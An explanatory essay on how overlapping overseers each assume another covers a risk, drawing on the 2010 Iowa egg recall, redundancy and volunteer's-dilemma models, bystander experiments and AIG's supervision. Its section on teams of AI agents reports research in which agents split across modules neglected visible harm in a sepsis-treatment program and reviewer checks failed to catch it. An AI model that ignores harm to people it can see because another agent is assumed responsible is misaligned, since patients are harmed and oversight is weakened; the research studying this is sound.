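# When overlapping oversight regimes each assume the other covers a risk

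## What overlap, gap and assumed coverage mean

Firms whose products can hurt people usually answer to several overseers, such as public regulators, private auditors and sometimes outside evaluators. Their powers often overlap. Assumed coverage occurs when one overseer leaves a danger alone because it believes another is dealing with it. Two overseers can then catch fewer dangers than one would, even though together they should catch more.

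In August 2010 two Iowa egg producers recalled more than 500 million eggs that might carry *Salmonella enteritidis*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning and occasionally kills. Health officials attributed more than 1,900 illnesses to the outbreak. The infection came from the hens' barns. Both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which traditionally had charge of such barns, and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the lead food-safety agency in the Department of Agriculture (USDA), could have inspected them. FSIS left the barns to FDA and never asked how often FDA visited them. *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012), an audit of the episode by the USDA Office of Inspector General, reports that FDA did not regularly visit laying barns and had never visited those of the company behind the recall.

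### The terms

An *oversight regime* is a set of rules together with the body that checks whether firms comply with them. Regimes *overlap* when two or more of them have authority over the same firm, product or risk, which can be established by reading statutes and contracts. A risk has *coverage* only when some body actually examines it and can act on what it finds, so a rule requiring inspections is not coverage by itself. Washington State requires quarterly inspections of egg packing plants, but *Egg facility inspections in WA still falling short of state requirements* (Ford, 2026) reports that the state's agriculture department missed 97 percent of them across fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The department said it lacked the staff, so by its account the cause was not assumed coverage.

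A *gap* is a risk that no regime covers in practice. Observing the risk does not by itself close the gap. An official of the Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS), the USDA agency that grades eggs for quality, told the auditors that he once found a company packing eggs where sewage was flowing up from a floor drain. He used his power to withhold the USDA grade mark, but the company went on packing ungraded eggs in the same area.

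*Reliance* means using another body's finding in place of one's own check. Regulators do this constantly, often with good reason, since nobody can rerun every laboratory test. But reliance requires a finding, so somebody must have examined the matter. *Assumed coverage* occurs when a regime does less about a risk because it falsely believes another regime covers it.

In the egg case, Iowa inspectors visited Wright County Egg, one of the two producers, in April 2010 and reported that a full inspection was unnecessary because a "full time USDA inspector" was on site. Strickler and Rand, in *Wright County Egg Farm*, found that this person was a grader, who examined shells and yolks and could not even walk through the henhouse, so the state had assumed coverage on the basis of a job title. The grading staff did notice problems, and CBS News' *USDA Report Cites Egg Farm for "Bugs" 30 Times* draws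 on their notes from the packing plant in the three months before the outbreak. USDA responded that egg grading is not a food safety programme. Financial supervisors have made similar but more expensive mistakes with firms including the insurer AIG and the payments company Wirecard.

### Three tests

A case counts as assumed coverage only if each body had the power to examine the risk, each did less because it believed the other was covering the risk, and that belief was false.

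Whether a regulator has power over a risk is the easiest thing to check, though people get it wrong. FSIS officials had long held that their responsibility for whole eggs stopped at carton labels and storage temperatures. In October 2011 the department's lawyers concluded that FSIS could also regulate barns adjoining packing plants, in coordination with FDA, so FSIS had this power without knowing it. It is less clear whether Iowa had power over the barns. The Iowa Legislature's *Egg Handlers* chapter gave a state department power over businesses that handle eggs but included an exemption for producers and hatcheries, so the inspectors may have had no right to enter the barns.

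Whether a body did less *because of* the other is a causal claim, and much harder to prove. A useful check is to imagine that someone had told the body the truth. Would it then have looked? For FSIS the evidence is mixed. The USDA Office of Inspector General blamed the agency's habit of treating egg safety as FDA's job. But FSIS officials also considered eggs a low-risk food, and even after the lawyers' opinion they maintained that they could choose whether to inspect barns. (By then FDA had a new egg rule and an inspection programme to go with it, so deferring to FDA had become a good deal more reasonable than it was in 2009.)

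FDA's absence seems to have had little to do with FSIS. FDA's egg safety rule did not apply to the largest producers until 9 July 2010, weeks before the recall, and before then the agency had no specific standards to inspect them against. Assumed coverage in its full form is mutual, with each body relying on the other, but it is enough to leave a gap if one body relies on another that is absent for its own reasons, as happened here.

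The false beliefs are well documented. Iowa's inspectors trusted the USDA grader. The grader's agency, AMS, trusted FDA and FSIS to decide whether eggs were safe, and so put its grade mark on more than 230 million of the eggs that the producers later recalled. FSIS in turn trusted FDA, which had never visited the producers.

### Failures that look the same from outside

Four other failures can end in the same outbreak, and each needs a different repair.

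There may be no body with authority over a risk. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites the complaint that American financial regulation left some non-bank firms entirely unregulated. Better communication between agencies cannot fix this, because only a legislature can grant the missing authority.

Overseers can also examine a risk and miss it. CIDRAP's *Food safety turns partisan in House hearing on tainted eggs* cites a congresswoman who pointed out that one private audit firm, AIB International, gave superior grades to Wright County Egg and to a peanut company right before each had to recall its products. A regulator who assumed that someone had audited these firms would have been right, but the audits were inadequate. A second audit that missed the same things would not have helped much.

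A captured regulator, one that has come to serve the firm it oversees, would stay passive even if it learned that no other agency was watching. Egg producers pay for USDA grading, which could suggest capture, but the auditors attributed AMS's failure to its officials' narrow view of what the grade mark meant. Overlap offers some protection against capture. Biber points out in *The More the Merrier*, a reply to Freeman and Rossi's article, that when two agencies can each act without the other, an interest group that wants to prevent action must capture both.

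Last, a firm may choose its own overseer and pick a lenient or discreet one. The laboratory of USDA's animal health agency knew more than four months before the recall that the company's barns had tested positive for salmonella. It told no other agency, because it had promised confidentiality to anyone who sent in samples. Its officials also feared, probably rightly, that if they alone had to report results, egg companies would take their samples to other laboratories. Companies would have had that incentive even if every agency had known exactly what the others were checking. A reporting duty on every laboratory would have removed it, and the officials said they would have no issue with one.

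### Overlap and gap in the same row

The table sets four risks against the three federal regimes as they stood around the time of the recall. Most entries come from the inspector general's audit. FDA's view of its own duties comes from congressional testimony by its principal deputy commissioner (Sharfstein, 2010).

| Risk | FDA | FSIS | AMS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in laying barns | Had authority; never visited this company's barns | Had authority over barns adjoining packing plants; left them to FDA | Paid audits of hen welfare, with no duty to report dirt | Overlap and gap |
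| Dirt in packing plants | Claimed primary responsibility for packaging; its egg rule set no sanitation standards for packing plants | Promised standards in 1999; had issued none by 2012 | Enforced its own standards, but only for eggs that would carry the grade mark | Overlap; gap for ungraded eggs |
| Warm storage | Own 45°F rule from July 2010 | Enforced a 45°F limit, leniently | Recorded cooler temperatures each quarter for FSIS | Overlap; weak coverage |
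| Poor shell or yolk quality | No grading role | No grading role | Graded eggs on the packing line | No overlap; covered |

Someone taking an inventory would have found plenty of authority over the barns. Filling in the last column requires asking who went to the barns and what they could do there.

Warm storage is a different case from the barns because FSIS knew about the problem and enforced the rules poorly, and no agency's belief about another contributed to the failure. Officials measured storage temperatures and sent them to FSIS, which could seize eggs or seek penalties. Almost 35 percent of egg companies still repeatedly stored eggs at temperatures that would not limit the growth of salmonella, one of them above 80°F. FSIS officials thought the risk was low and worried about litigation. Shell quality, which has a single regime, seems the most orderly of the four cases, though checking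 a shell is also easier than finding a bacterium.

Even the people overseeing egg safety disagreed about which agency was responsible for the packing plants. A 1999 joint plan assigned the barns to FDA and the packing plants to FSIS. In a 2001 pilot study, FSIS found sanitation "less than fair" at 17 of the 58 packing companies it visited, but it still wrote no standards. Yet in 2010 Sharfstein told Congress that FDA had primary responsibility for both the production and the packaging of shell eggs. Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds both agencies, disagreed. In the *DeLauro Statement on Expanded National Shell Egg Recall*, she said USDA was responsible for egg safety at processing plants, and she found it troubling that FDA was leading the investigation when it had never inspected the farm.

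### The regulatory commons

Confusion of this kind affects what regulators do beforehand. The legal scholar William Buzbee explained how in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), borrowing from the tragedy of the commons. Herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal, while all of them share the loss of grass. Buzbee's commons is a field of possible regulation that several regulators share, and the problem there is neglect rather than overuse.

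The argument starts with a problem that several regulators could take on but for which none has primacy, meaning that neither law nor custom puts one of them in charge. A regulator that acted would have to commit staff time, fight the industry and perhaps face a lawsuit, all on its own. Its reward would be doubtful, because if the policy worked, the harm would never happen, few people would notice, and the other regulators with a stake in the field could claim a share of any credit.

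If a regulator does nothing and the harm occurs, citizens and legislators can't easily tell whose failure it was. Each regulator can point at the others, so each gets only a little of the blame. The same confusion weakens pressure in advance, because people who want action don't know whom to petition. A regulator that expects acting to bring certain burdens and little reward will put its effort where it is plainly in charge. If all of them reason this way, the gap persists, and this may happen even when people can see it.

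FSIS behaved much as the theory predicts. Its officials said that sanitation standards for packing plants would take more than a year and cost a lot of money, and that they had more urgent priorities, such as dangerous *E. coli* and mad cow disease in beef. Meat was undisputedly under USDA jurisdiction. The theory explains FDA's behavior less well, because FDA had close to primary authority over the barns and still did not visit them.

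In Buzbee's argument, regulators in a commons can know that nobody is overseeing a risk and still stay away, whereas assumed coverage requires a false belief. The distinction matters for the remedy because information can correct a false belief but doesn't change incentives. False beliefs and incentives probably reinforce each other, though. FSIS could have learned the truth about the barns with a phone call, but the answer would have left it with a large and expensive problem and little prospect of thanks for taking it on. An agency in that position has little reason to ask.

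### Why legislatures keep sharing authority

Legislatures create a lot of shared authority despite this effect on regulators. Freeman and Rossi count fifteen federal agencies with a part in American food safety, and they collect several explanations, which don't exclude one another. Congressional committees each want a piece of new authority for the agencies they oversee. Sharing also lets members claim credit for decisions their constituents like and blame someone else's agency when things go wrong, so the diffuse blame that makes regulators less responsive in Buzbee's account is part of what appeals to legislators. Scattered authority is also harder for a president to control. Legislators may sincerely want to use the expertise of different agencies, or to make lobbying more expensive. Some shared authority is accidental, because decades of statutes have added up to an arrangement nobody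 would vote for.

Compromise is the explanation they develop most fully, using a model from McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989). In the case of vehicle emissions, the President, the House and the Senate each want a different balance between clean air and protection for established manufacturers, and each will accept only outcomes it prefers to doing nothing. Acting alone, either the Environmental Protection Agency or the highway safety agency would choose a standard outside the range acceptable to all three. If the agencies share the job, they have to settle somewhere between their two positions, and part of that middle ground lies inside the acceptable range. They might still settle outside it, but lawmakers who can't agree on a single regulator may be able to agree on using both.

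The word "redundancy" can refer to several different arrangements. Two agencies may hold essentially the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. They may hold neighbouring parts of one task, as in food safety. They may have separate missions that conflict in one place, as law enforcement and land management do on the border. Or every agency may have to approve before anything happens, as with some power lines across federal land. Assumed coverage seems most likely when agencies hold neighbouring parts of a task, because each can assume that an unexamined part belongs to the other. Where every agency must approve, each at least has to handle the proposal, although its approval doesn't prove that anyone examined it.

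Scholars disagree about how much harm this does. Freeman and Rossi list benefits of overlap, including insurance against a single agency's failure. That insurance loses value to the extent that each agency checks less carefully because the other exists. They also cite Jason Marisam, who argued in *Duplicative Delegations* (2011) that giving two agencies the same job most often leads one to abdicate it. Biber says the harm depends on the agencies, their internal cultures and the policy area, and that one agency stepping back may sometimes be desirable. He also says scholars need much more evidence on how agencies respond to one another. That seems right, and it means nobody has a reliable figure for how often overlap turns into a gap.

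Freeman and Rossi accept that some mergers of agencies make sense but give three reasons against merging as a general solution. First, Congress rarely manages it, because committees, agencies and the interests they serve defend what they have. Congress left the two main markets regulators separate after the financial crisis, and its 2011 food safety reform largely kept the existing division of responsibility. Second, a president can't carry out a large reorganisation without Congress. Third, a merger may move the problem inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, but disputes over jurisdiction in drug enforcement continued, and government auditors warned of duplicate investigations and danger to officers.

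The egg case supports that last point better than any example in their article. FSIS, AMS and the animal health agency already belonged to one department. Two weeks before the recall, an AMS inspector auditing hen welfare in the company's barns saw rodent activity and high levels of manure, some of the conditions that FDA later named as the probable cause of the contamination. AMS had no rule requiring it to share such findings, and it told neither FDA nor FSIS.

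## Why adding a second checker can make a miss more likely

The case for giving two agencies the same job comes from engineering. Ships, trains and cars carry spare components that take over when the main ones fail, and in 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments could become more reliable in the same way. He borrowed a result from the mathematician John von Neumann that adding components one at a time makes reliability grow geometrically, so a very dependable system may not cost much (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). Jonathan Bendor and others later turned Landau's argument into formal models.

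Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of faults. A second checker with the same miss rate, working independently, misses 10 percent of the faults that got past the first, so together they miss 1 percent. A third such checker would bring that down to 0.1 percent. In general, if each checker has a miss rate of *m*, the chance that *n* independent checkers all miss a fault is *m*ⁿ.

In *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition*, Li describes how theorists applied this idea to regulators. If one agency fails, another may do its work, and rivalry should keep both alert. Even when this works, extra checkers raise more false alarms. If two independent agencies each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound products, and either can block a sale, together they will block 19 percent of sound products.

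The calculation assumes that the checkers' misses are independent and that adding a second checker doesn't change how hard the first one works. Both assumptions are more realistic for spare pumps than for people.

### Misses that come together

Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) point out that redundant components rarely fail independently. The same external load may strain both, and identical parts share any design error. Overseers' failures aren't independent either when they read the same company file or use the same test.

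Correlation measures how far two checkers' misses go together. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when each checker misses exactly what the other misses. If both have miss rate *m* and the correlation is *ρ*, the chance that both miss a fault is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If each checker misses 10 percent of faults (*m*) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5 percent of faults. That is 5.5 times as many as if their misses were independent, but about half as many as one checker would miss alone.

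Adding more checkers may not help much if they all rely on the same company file. Suppose the file omits 5 percent of the company's faults. Everyone who relies on it will miss those, whether there are two readers or twenty. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, makes the general point that no amount of redundancy can push the failure rate below the rate of failures that share a single cause.

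Correlation alone can't make two checkers worse than one. If each misses 10 percent and their misses are perfectly correlated, the pair also misses 10 percent. A second checker makes a miss more likely only if someone behaves differently because of it.

### Checkers who relax

Suppose one careful checker working alone misses 10 percent of faults. When a second checker is added, each takes less care because it knows about the other, and each misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, 16 percent of faults (40% × 40%) get past both checkers, which is more than the single checker missed.

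Let *m* be the miss rate of a checker working alone and *q* the miss rate of each checker when there are two. The pair's miss rate is *q*², so the pair beats the single checker only if *q* is less than the square root of *m*. If *m* is 10 percent, the limit for *q* is about 32 percent, so each checker's miss rate can roughly triple before adding the second one does net harm.

That margin shrinks when the checkers tend to miss the same problems. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one careful checker once each misses more than about 17 percent of problems.

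| Arrangement | Each checker misses | All miss |
|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 10% | 10% |
| Two careful checkers, independent | 10% | 1% |
| Two careful checkers, correlation 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two relaxed checkers, independent | 40% | 16% |
| Two relaxed checkers, correlation 0.5 | 40% | 28% |

The two checkers need not relax equally. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a problem is the product of their miss rates. If the first checker works as carefully as before, any contribution from the second makes a miss less likely. If the second does nothing and the first eases off even slightly because it is counting on the second, the pair misses more than the first checker did alone. Sometimes neither checks, as at the Iowa barns, where FDA and FSIS each had a miss rate of 100 percent.

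### More guards, less security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards on power plants and weapons facilities, and emergency deployments began at once. Sagan warned that simply adding guards could backfire. Guards might shirk, relying on their colleagues. Managers might feel safer and take more risks. And each new guard might be an insider who was working with the attackers and could defeat the whole force.

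That last danger differs from correlated misses because a treacherous guard does harm that would not have happened without him. Someone who only reads a safety file usually can't do that.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, quantifies the shirking argument. A lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards, at 60 percent each, still do better than one, because at least one of them succeeds 84 percent of the time. Three do about as well as two. Four succeed 76 percent of the time, barely better than one, and five succeed only 56 percent of the time. Six never succeed, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

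Bunn objected that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. He found multiplication more plausible because facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think each guard becomes useless once there are more than a handful. Guards might also try harder when there are more of them. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay.

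No public data settled which curve was right. Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks with non-lethal weapons on both sides, but guards know when they are being tested and are less likely to shirk then. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, instead simulated a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Failures with a common cause made extra guards backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse. A simulation can show that the argument is internally consistent, but it can't measure how much real guards shirk.

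### The volunteer's dilemma

Sagan's numbers are based on the assumption that people take less care when others are doing the same job. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) offered a reason why sensible people might. In his game, every member of a group gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who acts gives up a smaller amount, *c*. For two regulators, *b* might be the value of preventing an outbreak and *c* the cost of an inspection.

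A player who is alone always acts, because *b* − *c* is more than nothing. With company, the best result for each player is that somebody else pays. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, works out what happens if all *N* players decide at the same moment and follow the same strategy. Each acts with some probability *p*, and in equilibrium acting and waiting must be worth the same, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option:

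*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1)]

The left side is the payoff from acting. The right side is the payoff from waiting, which brings in *b* whenever at least one of the other *N* − 1 players acts. Rearranging gives (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that all the *others* stay out equals *c*/*b*, whatever the size of the group. For nobody at all to act, the remaining player must stay out too, and the chance of that happening as well is

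(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

Each player is less willing to act in a larger group, so this probability rises with *N*. If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Players | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

In a very large group, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20 percent. Sharing the burden doesn't raise the players' expected payoff, which is *b* − *c* each, the same as a player would get by acting every time.

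Each player in this equilibrium knows the odds and gambles on them, so this isn't assumed coverage in the strict sense. With these costs, a regulator does better by waiting if it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to inspect. If both regulators wrongly think so, neither inspects, and the chance of a gap rises from 4 percent to 100 percent.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular player always acts and everyone else waits. The job then always gets done without duplicated effort, but the players have to know who that player is. Diekmann concluded that there is a definitive answer about what a rational player should do only in a version with free communication.

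Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, applied similar reasoning to government. In his mathematical model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences, which may oppose the principal's, and they choose their policies or how much effort to exert. Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agencies don't share its aims. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agencies may then accomplish less than one because each leaves the work to the others. He also found that a principal may not need redundancy if it can take the task away from an agency that does it badly.

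This complicates Landau's advice. A legislature that distrusts an agency has some reason to appoint a second one. But if it already has a willing agency, adding a second may give the first an excuse to do less.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory players in large groups volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the volunteer's dilemma once, for a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly the predicted rate. In groups of fifteen, 20 percent volunteered, far more than predicted, and the rate was about the same in a group of roughly a hundred. Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer.

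Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a similar pattern with repeated play and groups of two to twelve. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were *less* likely to end up with no volunteer. The researchers could explain this by adding some random variation to people's choices, because when many people each have a small chance of volunteering at random, at least one probably will.

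Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told participants that one unlucky member of their group had missed a $10 bonus, and that a single volunteer could make up most of the loss by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15 and 36 percent chose to volunteer as soon as they could, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters would name the donor. The researchers concluded that there are enough such people to overcome free-riding when a job needs only one volunteer.

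This is good news for large groups, but a firm or product seldom has fifteen overseers. In Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three, which are much closer to the usual situation, nobody volunteered in a third of the groups at the lower cost and in 59 percent at the higher cost. Inspecting a factory also takes more effort than clicking a button. Still, these results count against any claim that more overseers always mean more gaps, and they suggest that a keen agency can make up for several passive ones.

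In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) started from newspaper reports that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. (Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses.) They proposed that bystanders share both the responsibility and the potential blame, and that any one of them may assume somebody else is already helping, much as one overseer may assume another is covering a risk.

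Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. Then one of the speakers, who was actually a recording, seemed to have a violent epileptic seizure. Each student believed that either nobody else, one other student or four other students could hear it, and none could find out what the others were doing. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut out, and the average response time was 52 seconds. With one other listener, the figures were 62 percent and 93 seconds, and with four others, they were 31 percent and 166 seconds.

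The victim needs only one person to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance of that as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that each of *n* bystanders helps. By the end of the seizure, it was about 85 percent with one bystander, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five. Having more bystanders almost exactly offset the drop in each one's chance of helping. The square-root rule gives the same answer. A lone bystander failed to help 15 percent of the time, so two would break even if each failed 39 percent of the time, and the observed rate was 38 percent.

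Help did come later, though. After 45 seconds, a victim with one bystander had about a 50 percent chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance. These group figures are extrapolations, since each group had only one real participant. The samples were also small, with 13 students in the alone condition and 13 in the largest-group condition. Emergencies also differ from routine checking, for which field studies of double-checking are a better guide.

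Students in the larger groups told the researchers that they had been aware of the other bystanders but that this hadn't affected what they did, even though response rates were lower in those groups. A regulator's officials might deny just as sincerely that another agency's presence influenced them, so investigators trying to prove that the regulator assumed the other agency was covering a risk shouldn't put much weight on such denials.

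### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor. In experiments with them, researchers can read a full record of who checked what. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the groups did better on business goals but worse on safety and ethics. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

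In one of their tasks, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the builders had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs one agent did the whole job, while in the basic team a project manager split it into eight modules and gave each to a separate coding agent. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated each set-up about 30 times.

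The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only 1 and 5 with the two least capable models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

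Srinivasan and colleagues then used a language model to read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do each of these less often. Across the models, the single agent led the team by an average of 24 percentage points, which shrank to 4 once the researchers allowed for these behaviours. Agents in teams kept to their own modules even when they saw harm that they would have dealt with if working alone. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

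These agents had divided a job rather than checking the same thing, so the team more closely resembles agencies responsible for neighbouring parts of food safety. The closest set-up to a second checker required reviewers to approve each module. The researchers tried using separate reviewers, having coders review one another, having the manager review the work, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap.

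The most effective measure was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. A group chat closed part of the gap on the sepsis task for two of the models, so communication alone helped less than Diekmann's theory might suggest. The study covers only Anthropic's models. Because safety conflicted with cost, some of the teams' lower scores may reflect a different tradeoff rather than neglect.

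### When regulators race instead

Overlap can also make agencies do too much. In *Overzealous Rule Makers*, the economists Barbieri and Konrad (2021) analysed authorities that share the power to make rules but disagree about what the rules should be. An authority that dislikes the other's likely rule has a reason to act first, although they grant in *Regulatory Thickets*, a short account of the same work, that one might expect such authorities to wait for each other. The reason to act first grows stronger as the authorities' aims move further apart. The authorities with the most extreme views therefore tend to act, and may do so even when a rule's direct benefit to them is not worth the effort of writing it. This leads to too many rules, and to rules that are too extreme.

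A simplified calculation shows how this fits with the volunteer's dilemma. An agency can act and receive *b* − *c*, or it can wait, in which case the other agency acts with probability *p* and the first receives *v*. The agency does better by acting when *b* − *c* is greater than *p* × *v*. In the volunteer's dilemma, *v* equals *b*, because each agency gets the same benefit whichever one does the work. In a race, *v* is negative. Suppose that for an agency's own rule *b* is 4 and *c* is 5, while the rival's rule would do it 6 worth of damage. Acting loses the agency 1 and waiting loses it 6*p* on average, so it acts if it thinks the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of acting.

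Li found that agencies regulating foreign investment in China preferred to add their own approval requirements rather than compete to replace each other. Investors then faced long delays and higher costs. Li also lists shirked responsibility among the risks of requiring approval from several agencies.

### Which result to expect

A gap becomes more likely when two agencies want much the same outcome, when checking is expensive, and when neither can see what the other has done. The case of FSIS and the egg packing plants fits this description fairly well. FSIS had no reason to fear an FDA rule on packing plant cleanliness, so it could put off writing its own.

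Agencies race to regulate a risk only if they disagree and if acting first limits what the other can do. Writing a rule often does this, because the other agency then has to accept it, but inspecting a barn doesn't stop another agency from inspecting it too. Two agencies with different aims could therefore compete to write rules for the same risk while each leaves the inspections to the other, and a firm could face many rules that nobody enforces.

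The second checker is most likely to provide the insurance Landau had in mind if it uses different evidence or methods from the first, so that the two don't miss the same things. The first must also have a reason to keep working as if it were alone, such as not knowing about the second check or having to answer for its own misses whatever the second finds. In Ting's model, a second agency is worth more when the first doesn't want to do the job. Where the first is willing and careful, the second has less to add, and the main danger is that the first will start to rely on it.

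## Supervisors who rely on other supervisors: AIG and Wirecard

The law often requires financial supervisors to rely on one another. One financial group may own a bank, several insurers and a securities dealer, each with its own supervisor. If every supervisor examined every part of the group, it would have to answer the same questions many times. Legislators therefore tend to give each supervisor one part and tell it to use the others' findings on the rest.

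The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which made it easier for American banks, securities firms and insurers to combine, contained such an instruction. It required the supervisor of a group's parent company to coordinate with each subsidiary's *functional regulator*, the agency in charge of that line of business, such as a state insurance department. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010) explained what this meant at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that oversaw savings banks, or "thrifts", and the companies that owned them. Finn was a regional director at OTS.

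To learn about an insurer, OTS examiners started with the reports it had already sent to its own regulator, its public filings and its audited accounts. If the regulator couldn't supply what they needed, they could ask the insurer directly, but only to assess a material risk to the thrift or the holding company, compliance with a federal law that OTS enforced, or the controls on risks that might threaten the thrift. The first of these purposes is fairly broad, so although the Act steered OTS towards other regulators' work, examiners could still ask about anything that might cause the parent company to fail.

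Under the EU's Financial Conglomerates Directive, European supervisors can rely on a foreign agency's oversight of a whole group if they judge it equivalent to their own. This is a *deference clause*, a rule by which one regime accepts compliance with another regime in place of its own requirement. Some AI laws now contain such clauses. Germany used a different arrangement for company accounts until the end of 2021. A private panel examined the accounts first, and the public regulator stepped in only if something went wrong.

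### AIG and its savings bank

American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurer. At the end of 2007 it had combined assets of $1 trillion and did business in 130 countries. It also owned a savings bank, which opened in 2000 and had assets of $1.1 billion, about 0.1% of the group's total. Owning that bank made AIG a "savings and loan holding company", so the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) became the supervisor of the whole group.

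Agencies other than OTS regulated or licensed the companies that held about 85 percent of AIG's capital. The insurance departments of New York and Pennsylvania took the lead in the United States, and agencies in more than 100 countries supervised parts of the group. OTS asked the most relevant agencies for their assessments and signed information-sharing agreements with some of them. From 2006 it also held an annual meeting of supervisors, with one session closed to the company.

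In January 2007 OTS learned that the supervisor coordinating AIG's oversight under the EU directive considered OTS's supervision equivalent. Finn stressed that this gave OTS no new powers. He also testified that Congress had designed holding-company supervision to protect thrifts and their depositors, not primarily to keep the parent companies out of trouble. A European supervisor could reasonably have taken "equivalent" to mean that OTS's supervision did more than that.

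### Two ways to run out of cash

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary with assets of about $100 billion, sold credit default swaps. The seller of such a contract collects fees and promises to cover the buyer's losses if certain loans or bonds default. Most of its swaps were "super senior", meaning that it would pay only after losses on a pool of debts passed a threshold. The threshold was so high that credit rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to the layer of debt just below it. Some of these pools consisted largely of American subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit.

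The swaps could also use up AIG's cash before it owed anything for defaults, because the contracts required the subsidiary to post collateral in some circumstances, including a downgrade of AIG's own credit rating. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and the subsidiary couldn't meet the demands that followed. The next day, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took an 80 percent stake.

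The second drain was inside the regulated insurers. They lent out bonds from their investment portfolios and took cash as collateral, most of which they had to return or renew every two weeks on average. Securities lenders typically keep this cash in short-term investments, like Treasury bills, but AIG's insurers put much of it into AAA-rated mortgage securities that would take far longer to pay out. When those securities fell in value and the borrowers wanted their cash back, the programme didn't have enough to repay them. At its peak the portfolio held $90 billion, nearly as much as all the assets of Financial Products.

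A registered securities dealer within AIG managed most of this lending for the insurers. According to Finn, it worked under investment agreements that the insurers' own regulators had approved, so his testimony placed part of the responsibility on those regulators. State insurance regulators blamed the swaps subsidiary, over which they had no authority. Both complaints have some basis, although Finn had reason to spread the blame because he was speaking for an agency that Congress was about to abolish.

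### What OTS saw in 2007

One explanation for OTS's failure over the swaps is that it lacked the powers to deal with them. No agency regulated credit default swaps, and OTS had no mandate to protect the wider financial system. Finn recommended that a future holding-company supervisor have the power to set capital requirements, restrict activities, and exercise full enforcement authority over subsidiaries with no functional regulator. This implies that OTS found its own powers inadequate.

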